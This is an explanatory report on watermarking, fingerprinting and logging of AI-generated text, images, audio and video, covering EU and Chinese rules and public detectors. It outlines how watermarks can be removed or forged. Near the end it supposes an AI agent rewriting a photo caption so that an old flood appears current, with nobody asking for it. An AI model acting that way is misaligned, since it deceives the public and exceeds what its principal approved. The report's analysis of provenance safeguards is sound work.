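An unmarked model doesn't always choose the most precise word either. It draws a word at random from the plausible ones, and the watermark replaces one source of randomness with another. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, records considerable pushback against Gruber, including the argument that watermarking has no effect on quality. Gruber also describes the technique as using green and red lists that make some words a little more likely. This fairly describes the 2023 scheme, but Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which in its two-competitor form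 does not change the model's odds on average.

Gruber is still right that the words can differ. In a single sentence, the key may lead to "jumped" where chance would have led to "leaped", though the change is as likely to help as to hurt, so it does no damage on average. The reply also does not address the complaint about whose interests the watermark serves. People who pay for help with their writing gain little from a mark in their own text, just as drivers gain little from their own number plates. The case for both is that they benefit everyone else.

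Uuk reports that Dino Pedreschi, another chair of the drafting of the EU Code, agrees with Bontcheva that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. This fits the arithmetic, because a watermark detectable in 50 tokens would have to bias the model's token choices much more strongly than a distortion-free scheme can.

Anthropic reports that it found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests, but has published no figures from them. It describes its method only as "a version of" Google's and does not give the settings on which the formal guarantees depend.

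### What Claude's watermark carries

Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, all watermark their text, and the company has added the watermark to models as old as Opus 3. The watermark is in text from the Claude apps and the programming tool Claude Code, and in text that companies generate with recent Claude models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

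If Anthropic's detector finds no watermark, that doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from another company's model, which would have a different key. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

The watermark contains nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation, though Anthropic could have chosen to include such information. Fábrega and colleagues noted that a text watermark can typically hold only a few bits, but Guo and colleagues' method hides 36 bits in 200 tokens without changing the model's output probabilities. In their tests, the detector recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time. Thirty-six bits are enough to give each of 68 billion accounts its own number.

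Guo and colleagues want watermarks to show who requested a text, when, and from which version of a model. Claude's watermark avoids the surveillance risk of such marks, but it can identify only Anthropic.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions after the announcement. Some feared that others would find a watermark in their writing and assume that Claude had done all the work.

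### OpenAI, Google and other providers

OpenAI had a text watermark years before the EU required one. Insiders described it as 99.9% effective given enough text, according to The Decoder, but the company didn't release it. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced textGrain, which watermarks eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU. Developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere.

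The two companies therefore differ in where they apply watermarks. Claude's text carries a watermark wherever people use a supported model. ChatGPT's text may carry one in Paris but not in New York, and text from an app built on OpenAI's models may have none unless the developer asks for it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo reports that, by the company's own figures, the share of passages its detector catches falls from about 80% to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words.

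Google has watermarked text in Gemini since 2024 and has published the code for SynthID-Text, so other developers can use it with their own keys. As signatories of the EU Code, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also committed to watermarking all but very short texts.

Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

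## Watermarks in images, audio and video

A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, and people don't notice if many of them shift slightly. Google's watermark can hide 136 bits in an image of that size, while Guo and colleagues' text method hides 36 bits in 200 tokens. But pictures also get rougher treatment than text, because platforms compress them and users crop them, apply filters and add captions.

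### Two networks trained together

Most recent systems use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, leaving it nearly unchanged. The decoder checks any picture for the pattern and, in many systems, extracts the message it carries.

Developers train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software randomly damages it in ways such as cropping, compression or added noise, and the decoder tries to detect the mark. The decoder also gets unmarked pictures with the same kinds of damage, which it should not flag. After each round, the software adjusts both networks to reduce mistakes, so the encoder gradually learns to make marks that survive the damage.

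Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's image watermark and express this goal as a formula:

minimise E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder and τ is random damage. The correct answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. E is the average over many pictures and kinds of damage. The first term penalizes missed marks, and the second penalizes false alarms. The condition at the end keeps *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, within a limit ε.

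Raising ε makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. A longer message is harder to recover because more bits have to survive. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested PixelSeal, an open watermark with a 256-bit message, at several strengths. At the weakest, 90.7% of the bits survived ordinary JPEG compression, compared with 98.8% at one and a half times that strength and 99.8% at double. Each increase also moved the picture further from the original.

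Even at the middle setting, the complete message survived in only 31.8% of the pictures. A verifier who knew which message to expect could still recognise all of them, because a near match is enough, but an editor who receives a picture from a stranger has no expected message to compare it with.

### Marking after generation or during it

An encoder of this kind works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any model. Other methods add the watermark while the picture is being generated. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A secret key can determine the starting noise, much as a key supplies the random numbers in text watermarking. The detector then works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. Another method, Stable Signature, retrains part of the generator so that every picture it makes carries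 the same message.

The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) favours building the watermark into the generator as more secure and resilient. Google chose to add it after generation, largely for practical reasons. It has many generators and keeps replacing them, so tying a watermark to each one could require a growing collection of detectors. Google also expects decoders to run far more often than encoders, because platforms and search engines may eventually check most of what people share. Detecting a watermark by working backwards through a diffusion model is slow at that scale.

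Google's watermark slightly alters every picture. Some built-in methods don't reduce the quality of individual pictures, but they can reduce the variety among them, as some text watermarks do. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, gives the example of Gaussian Shading, which takes its starting noise from a region set by the key. Each picture looks normal, but all pictures made with the same key start in the same region. A later method, the PRC watermark, avoids this problem by choosing a new region each time.

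### Google's tests

Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by the time the SynthID-Image paper appeared in October 2025. A year later the figure was 180 billion images and videos, which suggests rapid growth, although the first count includes video frames and the second includes videos.

During development, Google's staff compare marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and try to pick out the marked one. They usually aim for a watermark they identify correctly only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Outside raters see one picture at a time and look for flaws, as an ordinary viewer might. In the published comparison, each watermark received 10,000 ratings, half for marked pictures. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws. Two competitors did well on automatic measures of image quality but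 poorly with human raters, so a good automatic score is weak evidence that a watermark is invisible.

Gowal and colleagues then tested detection on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday changes, including rotation, compression, filters and added text. They set each detector to flag about 0.1% of unmarked photographs under the strongest changes. The table shows the share of marked photographs that four of the detectors found.

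| Watermark | Message length | All changes, random strength | All changes, greatest strength | Spatial changes, greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 78.8% | 68.8% | 25.8% |

SynthID-O's results are excellent, but part of its lead probably reflects the fact that Google chose the changes and had developed the watermark with a similar list in mind. Kazempourradi and colleagues provide some outside support for its competitors' weak scores. When they kept only the central half of a picture's height and width, Video Seal and every version of TrustMark did no better than chance. Their benchmark does not include SynthID because they tested only openly available models.

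The figures in the table cover only everyday changes, not deliberate attacks. According to the paper, attackers might want to remove the mark, forge it, alter its message, or copy the system and its secrets. Their chances of success depend on their access, which can range from a few marked pictures to complete copies of both networks. Google doesn't expect perfect security, but it tries to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out on a large scale, partly by tying the pattern to each picture's content so that it is hard to transfer to another picture.

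Training the networks to resist more kinds of attack can make the mark more visible or detection less reliable. Some pictures, such as logos in a few flat colours, have so little detail that even an ordinary mark is hard to hide, and Google may leave nearly uniform images unmarked. Google can replace a weak decoder at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their existing marks.

In 2025 only trusted testers could use Google's detector. Opening it to the public helped editors, but it also let attackers check whether their attacks had worked.

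### Sound and video

Kazempourradi and colleagues found that AudioSeal, an open system from Meta, had the best overall balance of quality, robustness, speed and cost among the audio watermarks they tested. Like the image systems, it uses one network to add a quiet signal and another to detect it. Its developers drew on auditory masking, the way louder sounds make quieter ones hard to hear. The detector analyses each tiny slice of a recording separately, so it could in principle locate one synthetic sentence in an otherwise genuine interview.

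AudioSeal's message is 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 different messages, enough to identify a company or a model but far too few to give every recording its own number. In the benchmark, a recording counted as marked when the detector flagged at least 80% of it, and the detector never flagged more than 24% of an unmarked recording. This is encouraging, but the test used only 46 different clips. The researchers calculated that showing a false alarm rate below one in a thousand recordings would take 3,688 independent recordings with no false alarms.

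A video can carry the same mark in many frames, which gives the detector more evidence. Marking every frame takes a lot of computation, so Video Seal runs its encoder on only some frames and copies the pattern to those in between. Fritz notes that this can leave faint flaws in flat areas or during fast movement. Most older video watermarks were designed for copyright protection, and researchers have done little to test them on AI-generated video.

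### Removal and forgery

Determined people can often remove a watermark, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this to continue. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without badly damaging the content. They proved that no strong watermark is possible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the original request.
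- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermarking method the provider used, so the result would still hold if the provider kept the detector private.

Under the theorem, an attack succeeds if its output is as good a response as the original, even if the meaning is different. A cheating student, for example, would be satisfied with a different essay that earned the same grade. Someone who needs to preserve every detail of a particular picture has a harder task, but a fake picture of Merz with Epstein would be just as damaging in many other versions.

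Zhang and colleagues also removed watermarks made by three text methods and two image methods, with only minor loss of quality. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because a model that can make good pictures can usually judge them too. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, stress that the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't make every watermark useless. A watermark that survives ordinary handling can still expose careless users, make deception harder and help developers keep AI-generated material out of their training data. Article 50 requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, so the theorem doesn't make the law impossible to obey.

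Successful removal is also hard to notice. A broken signature shows that a file has changed, but a picture that has lost its watermark looks like any other unmarked picture. An inspector would need another source to know that it had been watermarked.

Forgery means putting a provider's mark on content that the provider's system never made. Susser and colleagues note that a traditional watermark is meant to show that something is authentic and should therefore be hard to forge, while an AI watermark should above all be hard to remove. But people also use AI watermarks to allege that content is AI-generated, so forgery matters for them too. If someone forged Google's mark on a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe, a detector meant to provide transparency would wrongly identify the photograph as AI-generated and support the politician's claim that it was fake.

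Making a watermark more robust can make this problem worse. A decoder that can find the mark in a heavily edited picture may also find it in one edited to show something quite different. The mark would be genuine, but the provider would not have made the picture people now see. Fritz suggests using a strict version of a watermark for secure verification and a more tolerant one for general detection. Google has considered requiring a picture to match a stored fingerprint as well as carry the right mark.

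A detector can also misattribute a picture when nobody has forged a watermark. Fritz expects false positives to be close to zero for a well-designed watermark. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, however, the built-in detectors of the TrustMark versions flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of 85 unmarked pictures, checking each one in its original form and after three ordinary changes. The sample is small, but such rates would be far too high for a newspaper. The researchers recommend checking for the specific message the verifier expects, but this only helps verifiers who know the message.

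### Which generators mark their pictures

Even a perfect watermark can't identify pictures from generators that don't use it. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty applied. They chose the generators from search results, Apple's App Store and popular listings on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two pictures with each generator, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files with metadata tools and the available watermark detectors, and read each generator's documentation and any public code.

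| Type of system | Examined | Any machine-readable mark | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App uses another company's model and says so | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App does not say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 8 |

The total of 19 (38%) is on the high side because it includes five systems that marked only some of their pictures. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to lose, and only one of these, Gemini, also had an invisible watermark. But the total may also leave out watermarks that companies did not disclose or whose detectors were private.

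Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both provided watermarking software with some of their models, but many apps built on those models produced unmarked pictures. The large companies that marked their output often also ran social networks or search engines, so they had their own reasons to recognise AI-generated pictures.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count since Article 50 took effect, but there are signs of progress. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT's pictures carried only C2PA metadata, whereas Google's public detector now also covers content from OpenAI. The list of companies that signed the EU Code is a poor substitute for a new count. It omits Stability AI, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI, which all marked their pictures in the study. The companies that did sign have promised to mark content, but the list does not show how much of their content carries a working mark.

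### Models that anyone can download

Watermarking is hardest to ensure with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. If the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, the person running the model can skip that step. A watermark built into the weights is harder to leave out, but that person can also change the weights.

Building watermarks into models could still make a big difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most apps that named an outside model relied on a few suppliers, mainly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. If those suppliers built robust watermarks into their models, small apps would mark their pictures by default, and removing the mark would take deliberate effort. This is a strong argument for marking during generation in open models, even if Google's approach suits a company that controls its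 own systems.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source systems from some requirements, but not from the marking duty in Article 50. However, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that this duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A model generally becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface.

A developer that only publishes a model's weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything, while a two-person company that turns them into an app does, even though the developer would usually be better able to build a robust watermark. The researchers suggested treating developers that offer ready-to-use online access to their models as providers of systems, so that the duty would cover more of them. It would still not apply to private users who run a downloaded model at home, because they are outside the Act.

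## Logs, fingerprints and the question of who is responsible

An attacker can damage the watermark in a picture but normally can't reach the provider's records. If the provider kept a copy or fingerprint of what its system made, software can compare a disputed picture with those records even when every mark is gone. The EU Code leaves both logging and fingerprinting optional, and IPTC notes that they need a registry database, which someone has to build and maintain.

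### Matching a disputed picture

If the provider had kept fingerprints, an editor could check the fake picture of Merz with Epstein like this:

1. The provider's system generates the picture, and software computes a fingerprint before the user receives it.
2. The software stores the fingerprint with the time, the model version and, if the provider chooses, the user's account.
3. Days later, the editor uploads a copy of the picture to the provider's checking page.
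4. The software computes the copy's fingerprint in the same way.
5. It searches the database for fingerprints that are identical or close enough.
6. It reports any match, ideally after comparing the copy with the original, if the provider kept that too.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) likens a fingerprint to a hash. The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash of the kind C2PA uses. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so false matches are not a concern. But if a platform compressed the picture before the editor saved it, its hash will be completely different and the search will find nothing.

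A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture, such as compression. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if their 64-bit codes differ in no more than, say, ten places. Compression barely affects the brightness of a whole square, so most of the code stays the same. Cropping or mirroring moves shapes into other squares, so the software may miss the match.

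Perceptual hashes can also match pictures that they shouldn't. Two press photographs taken a second apart at the same podium may have nearly the same hash. A genuine photograph of a crowd may also have nearly the same hash as a doctored version with one small face replaced. An editor would still have to compare the two pictures by eye.

The law firm PLMJ describes fingerprinting as better suited to sound and pictures than to text. For text, a provider can store the full output and search it for similar passages. One method compares short sequences of words. A text of 100 words contains 96 overlapping sequences of five words, and changing one word alters at most five of them. Changing every fifth word alters all 96, although four fifths of the words stay the same.

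Another method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for stored texts with similar numbers. This can find a paraphrase, but it can also match two reports of the same court ruling by journalists who never saw each other's work.

Unlike a watermark, a text search can identify a sentence about Newton's *Principia* in a log even if the wording was almost inevitable. But many people will have written the same sentence, so a match shows only that the system once produced these words, not that this copy came from it. Someone could also paste a journalist's article into a chatbot and ask for it back unchanged, which would put the article in the log. A log entry dated after the article's publication would help to clear the journalist.

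### Storage and false matches

Fingerprints take up little space. If each of Google's 180 billion watermarked images and videos were a picture with a 64-bit fingerprint, the fingerprints would total about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing the pictures themselves, at one megabyte each, would take 180 petabytes, or 125,000 times as much.

Short fingerprints produce too many false matches when the database is large. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, about one pair in 100 million would differ in ten places or fewer. At that rate, a search through 180 billion entries would return about 1,800 false matches for every picture an editor submitted.

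A 256-bit code that allowed 40 differences would make chance matches extremely unlikely and still need less than six terabytes. It could still match different pictures that look alike. A stricter limit would reduce those matches but miss more altered copies. The provider could settle doubtful cases by comparing the pictures, but only if it had paid to store them and its users had accepted this.

### From a match to a responsible person

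Even if the match is correct, the editor learns only which company's system made the picture, and when. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, distinguishes three grounds for holding someone responsible: they caused the outcome, they were at fault, or they had a duty. For the Merz picture, each ground could make a different party responsible. The provider's system helped to cause the picture, the user who wanted a forgery was at fault, and a newspaper has a duty to check what it prints. A watermark is evidence only about the provider's part.

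Good technical evidence may not be enough to single out one responsible person. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 soon after its software failed 37 seconds into the flight. Investigators could explain the failure in detail, but they spread responsibility across programmers, requirements engineers, testers and managers, and nobody was held directly responsible. A synthetic picture is also handled by many people, who have usually never met.

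Kroll's later paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) proposes traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. Traceability means establishing how a system worked and how and why people created it, and connecting the records of this to the aims of whoever oversees the system. For a disputed picture, this raises four questions.

| Question | Watermark | Provider's log | Missing from both |
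|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone decide? | To use this provider's system | The request, the output and the time | The decision to publish, and the caption |
| Who decided it? | Normally no information | An account, if the provider recorded it | The person behind the account, and everyone who published the picture |
| On what basis? | No information | Perhaps a hint of the purpose in the request | The user's reasons, and any checks an editor made |
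| Who can review it? | Anyone with access to the detector | The provider, and anyone it or the law allows to look | Someone with the power to question the people involved |

Tracing a picture to an account does not necessarily identify the person who made it, because several people may share the account or a thief may have used it. If the picture came from an app built on the provider's model, the provider's log may show only the app company's account. Identifying the user's account then depends on whether that company kept its own log.

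Kroll also requires that the record faithfully describe what happened, that nobody have altered it since, and that both facts be evident to the reviewer and to anyone who relies on the reviewer's judgement. A private log does badly on the last condition, because if the provider reports no match, the editor can't tell whether the entry never existed or somebody deleted it.

The provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its log every day, much as Nemecek and colleagues suggested for watermark settings. This would expose later deletions but not outputs the provider never logged. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if nobody acts on them, and advises designers to work out what oversight is needed before deciding what to record.

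By that test, some of the most useful records have nothing to do with the AI provider. *Decision Provenance* (2018) recommends recording which legal entity data came from, where it went, how people processed it and what staff did. A newspaper could note who sent the Merz picture, which checks the picture desk made and who approved it. This note would help a press regulator more than a watermark would, because it concerns the decision to publish.

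*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs so that regulators can check how they operated. Article 50 does not require an ordinary image generator to keep such logs.

### Europe keeps the creator out of the mark

In paragraph 94 of its guidelines, the European Commission states that providers should not process information about a creator for marking and detection, and should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is finished. This matters to the editor too, because the uploaded picture may show identifiable people.

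The restriction covers only one purpose, so it doesn't seem to stop a provider from keeping account records for billing or security if data protection law allows it. A court that wanted to know who requested the Merz picture would have to obtain those records through ordinary legal procedures, and the provider might have deleted them by then.

IPTC explains that the Code allows personal information in a file's metadata if the user asks for it or it is strictly necessary, preferably separate from the AI entry. A photographer can therefore add their name to a picture's metadata without other users having to do the same.

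Leaving the creator's identity out of the mark protects people who use AI for a private letter or a cartoon about a minister, but it also means the mark alone cannot identify who made a forgery. The omission is reasonable for a rule that applies to everything a system produces, most of which is harmless. A log that linked every output to a name would expose millions of people to find a few forgers. Logs of text would be especially revealing, because people ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

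Fingerprints reduce this exposure but don't remove it. Even if the database contained only hashes, an employer could use a public checking service like the one Knott proposed to find out whether a resignation letter was AI-generated. Watermark detectors carry a similar risk.

### China's labels and logs

China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025; title translated) put more emphasis on tracing. Four government bodies issued these rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies them, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

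The rules require two kinds of sign. Visible or audible labels apply to certain services listed in earlier regulations. These labels include a notice in or around a text, a spoken message or rhythmic signal in a recording, and a prominent sign on a picture or at the start of a video. If users can download the content, the file must also carry the label.

The hidden sign is a metadata entry in the file that records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a content number. China's rules only encourage watermarks, whereas the EU Code requires them for most content. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, officials chose this mix because most platforms could manage and afford it.

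Platforms have duties that Article 50 does not impose on them. They must check the metadata of what people upload and add a notice, whose wording depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata shows that the content is synthetic, the notice states this as a fact.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the notice says that it may be.
- If neither applies but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it is suspected to be.

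These grades are more accurate than a single "AI" label would be. In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a content number into the metadata. Geopolitechs reports that, to limit costs, the metadata keeps only the most recent platform's entry. Someone investigating a picture that had spread through five apps would find the provider and the fifth app, but not the app where it first appeared.

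Article 9 lets a provider supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it, once an agreement sets out the user's duties. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. *China Released New Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the same account. In a rough English translation, the logs include "information on the provided objects", which seems to mean the recipients. The exception mentions only visible labels, so the file should still have its hidden label.

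Conventus Law notes that China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", an official term for generating or altering content with AI, already required providers to keep logs and add hidden labels. But Article 9 links the log to the cases where tracing is most likely to matter. An investigator who finds a suspicious file could read the provider's code and the content number, then ask the provider for the recipient's identity. The provider could use the number to find the recipient quickly if the log also records it.

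Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or offer tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" should protect someone who accidentally removes a label by compressing a picture. Most of the American bills did not protect such people.

The system is still easy to evade, because a screenshot removes the metadata. The log may also be gone if a fake resurfaces after seven months. A more basic concern is who can use the records, since the records that identify a fraudster would also identify someone who mocked an official. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not guarantee that the forum itself will act fairly. China's rules do more than Europe's to make users answerable to the authorities, but they also intrude more on users' privacy.

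### Marks that identify an account

A provider could put the user's identity into the watermark itself, and would then not need to match content against a database of outputs. Susser and colleagues consider this realistic for video and pictures but much less so for text, which has little room for a strong personal mark. Guo and colleagues' 36-bit method suggests that text has more room than that.

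A simplified version of their method uses the earlier line of tropical fruits, where mango covers 0 to 0.5 and papaya covers 0.8 to 0.95. Suppose the secret key gives 0.62, which would normally produce "lychee". To send a message, the software first shifts the number by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, starting again from 0 if it passes 1. A shift of 0.25 gives 0.87, so the software writes "papaya".

A detector with the key can recover the starting number, 0.62. When it finds "papaya", it can work out that the shift was 0.25. "Mango" would be less informative because shifts of 0.5 and 0.75 both produce it, so the detector combines evidence from many words. The shifts don't change the model's odds of choosing each word, since a random number between 0 and 1 is just as random after a shift.

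Unlike the detectors for simpler text watermarks, this one needs the length of each fruit's stretch, so it requires the original model or a similar one from the same family. With a similar model, Guo and colleagues still recovered the complete message more than 90% of the time.

A 36-bit message can identify fewer accounts if it also has to include other information, such as a date. Covering 11 years of dates takes 12 bits, which leaves 24 bits, enough for about 17 million accounts. That is plenty for a company's in-house model but too few for a popular chatbot.

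Errors are more serious when the message identifies a person. A provider might have a billion accounts, with their numbers scattered among all those that 36 bits allow. If each of the 8.3% of readings that failed in the main test had produced a random number, about one text in 800 would have pointed to the wrong account. The method includes checks that help repair errors, and a careful provider would name nobody when the reading was uncertain. But a provider that checked millions of texts would need a very low error rate to avoid accusing innocent people.

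Guo and colleagues argue mainly from cases of misuse inside organisations and of text that people repost anonymously. If an employee used a bank's private model to write fraudulent letters, an account number in the text could identify the culprit even after the letters had been sent. Such a number could also identify a nurse who used a hospital's model to draft an anonymous complaint about patient safety. The nurse's example shows why employees might be more wary of watermarks than the companies that buy the AI services, as Susser and colleagues expect.

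Forgery would also be worse. Susser and colleagues explain that with most current methods, anyone who has the detector also has the key to write the mark. A dishonest insider with the detector could therefore put a colleague's number into a text the colleague never requested.

A safer design would put only a random entry number in the mark and keep the link to the account in a separate log, which the provider would open only under a court order. Outsiders who decoded the mark would learn nothing about the user. The user would still depend on the provider to guard the log, and on the courts to refuse weak requests.

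### AI agents that act for someone

An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking a trip, answering letters or negotiating a purchase. It can affect people who never chose to deal with an AI system, and they may need to know who will honour any agreement it makes. In paragraph 31 of the guidelines, the European Commission therefore wants agents that interact with people to disclose that they are artificial and say whom they are acting for.

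Providers who are unsure whom an agent will meet should design it to identify itself as an AI system whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, the agent should also remind the person who instructed it that it is an AI system.

Anyone can program an agent to give a false name, so the Commission suggests verifiable credentials. The EU's digital identity wallets, which store electronic proofs of who someone is, could also hold proof of an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. A shop could check this proof before accepting an order.

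The second disclosure goes beyond the wording of the law. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could challenge the demand for a name. That demand is also hard to reconcile with the rule that marks should not identify the creator. A witness who emails a picture to a newspaper can stay anonymous, and the mark in the picture will not identify her. But if she asks an agent to send it, paragraph 31 calls for the agent to name her, with no exception for confidential sources.

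The difference makes more sense for contracts, where the other party needs someone it can hold to the agreement. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a similar principle from NIST, under which people can trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken".

Much of what an agent does carries no mark of AI origin. The Commission excludes web requests, browser actions and machine-to-machine messages from the marking duty because people are not meant to see them. An agent could therefore buy the rights to a picture and place it in a newspaper's publishing system without leaving a mark on either action.

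Knowing whom an agent acted for also doesn't settle who was at fault. Suppose a photographer tells an agent to sell her pictures, and it rewrites a caption so that an old flood appears to be today's. The agent acted for her, but she may never have approved the change. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent record the situation at each decision, the options it considered, what it chose and why, and the results. A newspaper that bought the picture could then use the record to find out whether she had asked for a more topical caption or the agent had added the false date unprompted.

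The record may also contain other clients' information if the agent was working for several at once. *Designing for Accountable Agents* concedes that there may be no provably correct amount of information for an agent to keep, and that organisations may have to set their own rules.

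## Detectors and what their results prove

Most people who receive a suspicious picture or text cannot inspect a provider's log or an agent's records, so they usually start by running the item itself through a detector. As of December 2026, they need to try several detectors, and an ordinary reader may not have access to any for text.

### What an editor can check today

| Detector | What it looks for | Who may use it |
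|---|---|---|
| Google's public detector | SynthID watermarks from Google and its partners | Anyone |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's SynthID watermarks and signed metadata in images, its watermarks in audio, its metadata in PDFs | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI's textGrain watermark | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Anthropic's file checker | Signed metadata from Claude | Anyone |
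| Anthropic's text detector | Claude's text watermark | Approved regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses |
| C2PA validators | Signed metadata from any company | Anyone |

Uploading a picture to two or three detectors covers a good part of the market. A suspicious article is harder to check. A newspaper can apply to Anthropic for access, but it doesn't seem to qualify at OpenAI, which for now limits its programme to institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results. This looks narrower than the access the EU Code promises to media and fact-checkers.

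A positive result from OpenAI's page means that one of the company's tools probably processed the file. It doesn't show whether the tool made the picture or only edited it, who asked for it, or whether the picture is accurate. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* makes similarly limited claims about its results. The check runs in the browser, so the file never leaves the user's computer, which matters to a newspaper holding a picture from a confidential source.

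Some answers mix two kinds of evidence. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explained that Gemini would look for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning". A detected watermark is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's opinion that a hand looks odd, so users need to know which they have been given. The Code therefore requires signatories to state, where they can, whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. They must also let users download a signed copy of the result, with the time and a hash of the content. An editor could later use this copy to show what the detector had reported before publication.

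### One key for each provider

A watermark detector has to recompute a pattern that a secret key produced, so it finds only marks made with the keys it holds, even if other marks use the same method. For example, Anthropic uses a version of Google's text watermark, but a detector with only Google's key would not detect the watermark in Claude's text.

In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and watermark its output, each with a different key. Someone who finds a post on social media would have to run it through 100 detectors to check for a watermark.

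This would be slow and would produce false alarms. If each of 100 detectors wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, a text written without AI has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even with a false positive rate of 0.1% each, the chance would be almost 10%.

The European Commission's Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. They must use at least one of these methods:

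- A standard way to send queries to the right detectors and interpret the answers.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.
- A shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join.
- Another solution that connects signatories' detectors comparably well.

A signpost avoids most false alarms because the editor asks only one company. But if anyone can read the signpost, an attacker can probably find and remove it. The watermark would remain, but the editor would no longer know whose detector to use. A standard query system would work without a signpost, though it might have to try every detector. A shared detector would save the editor time, but it would need a stricter threshold for each key to keep false alarms from adding up.

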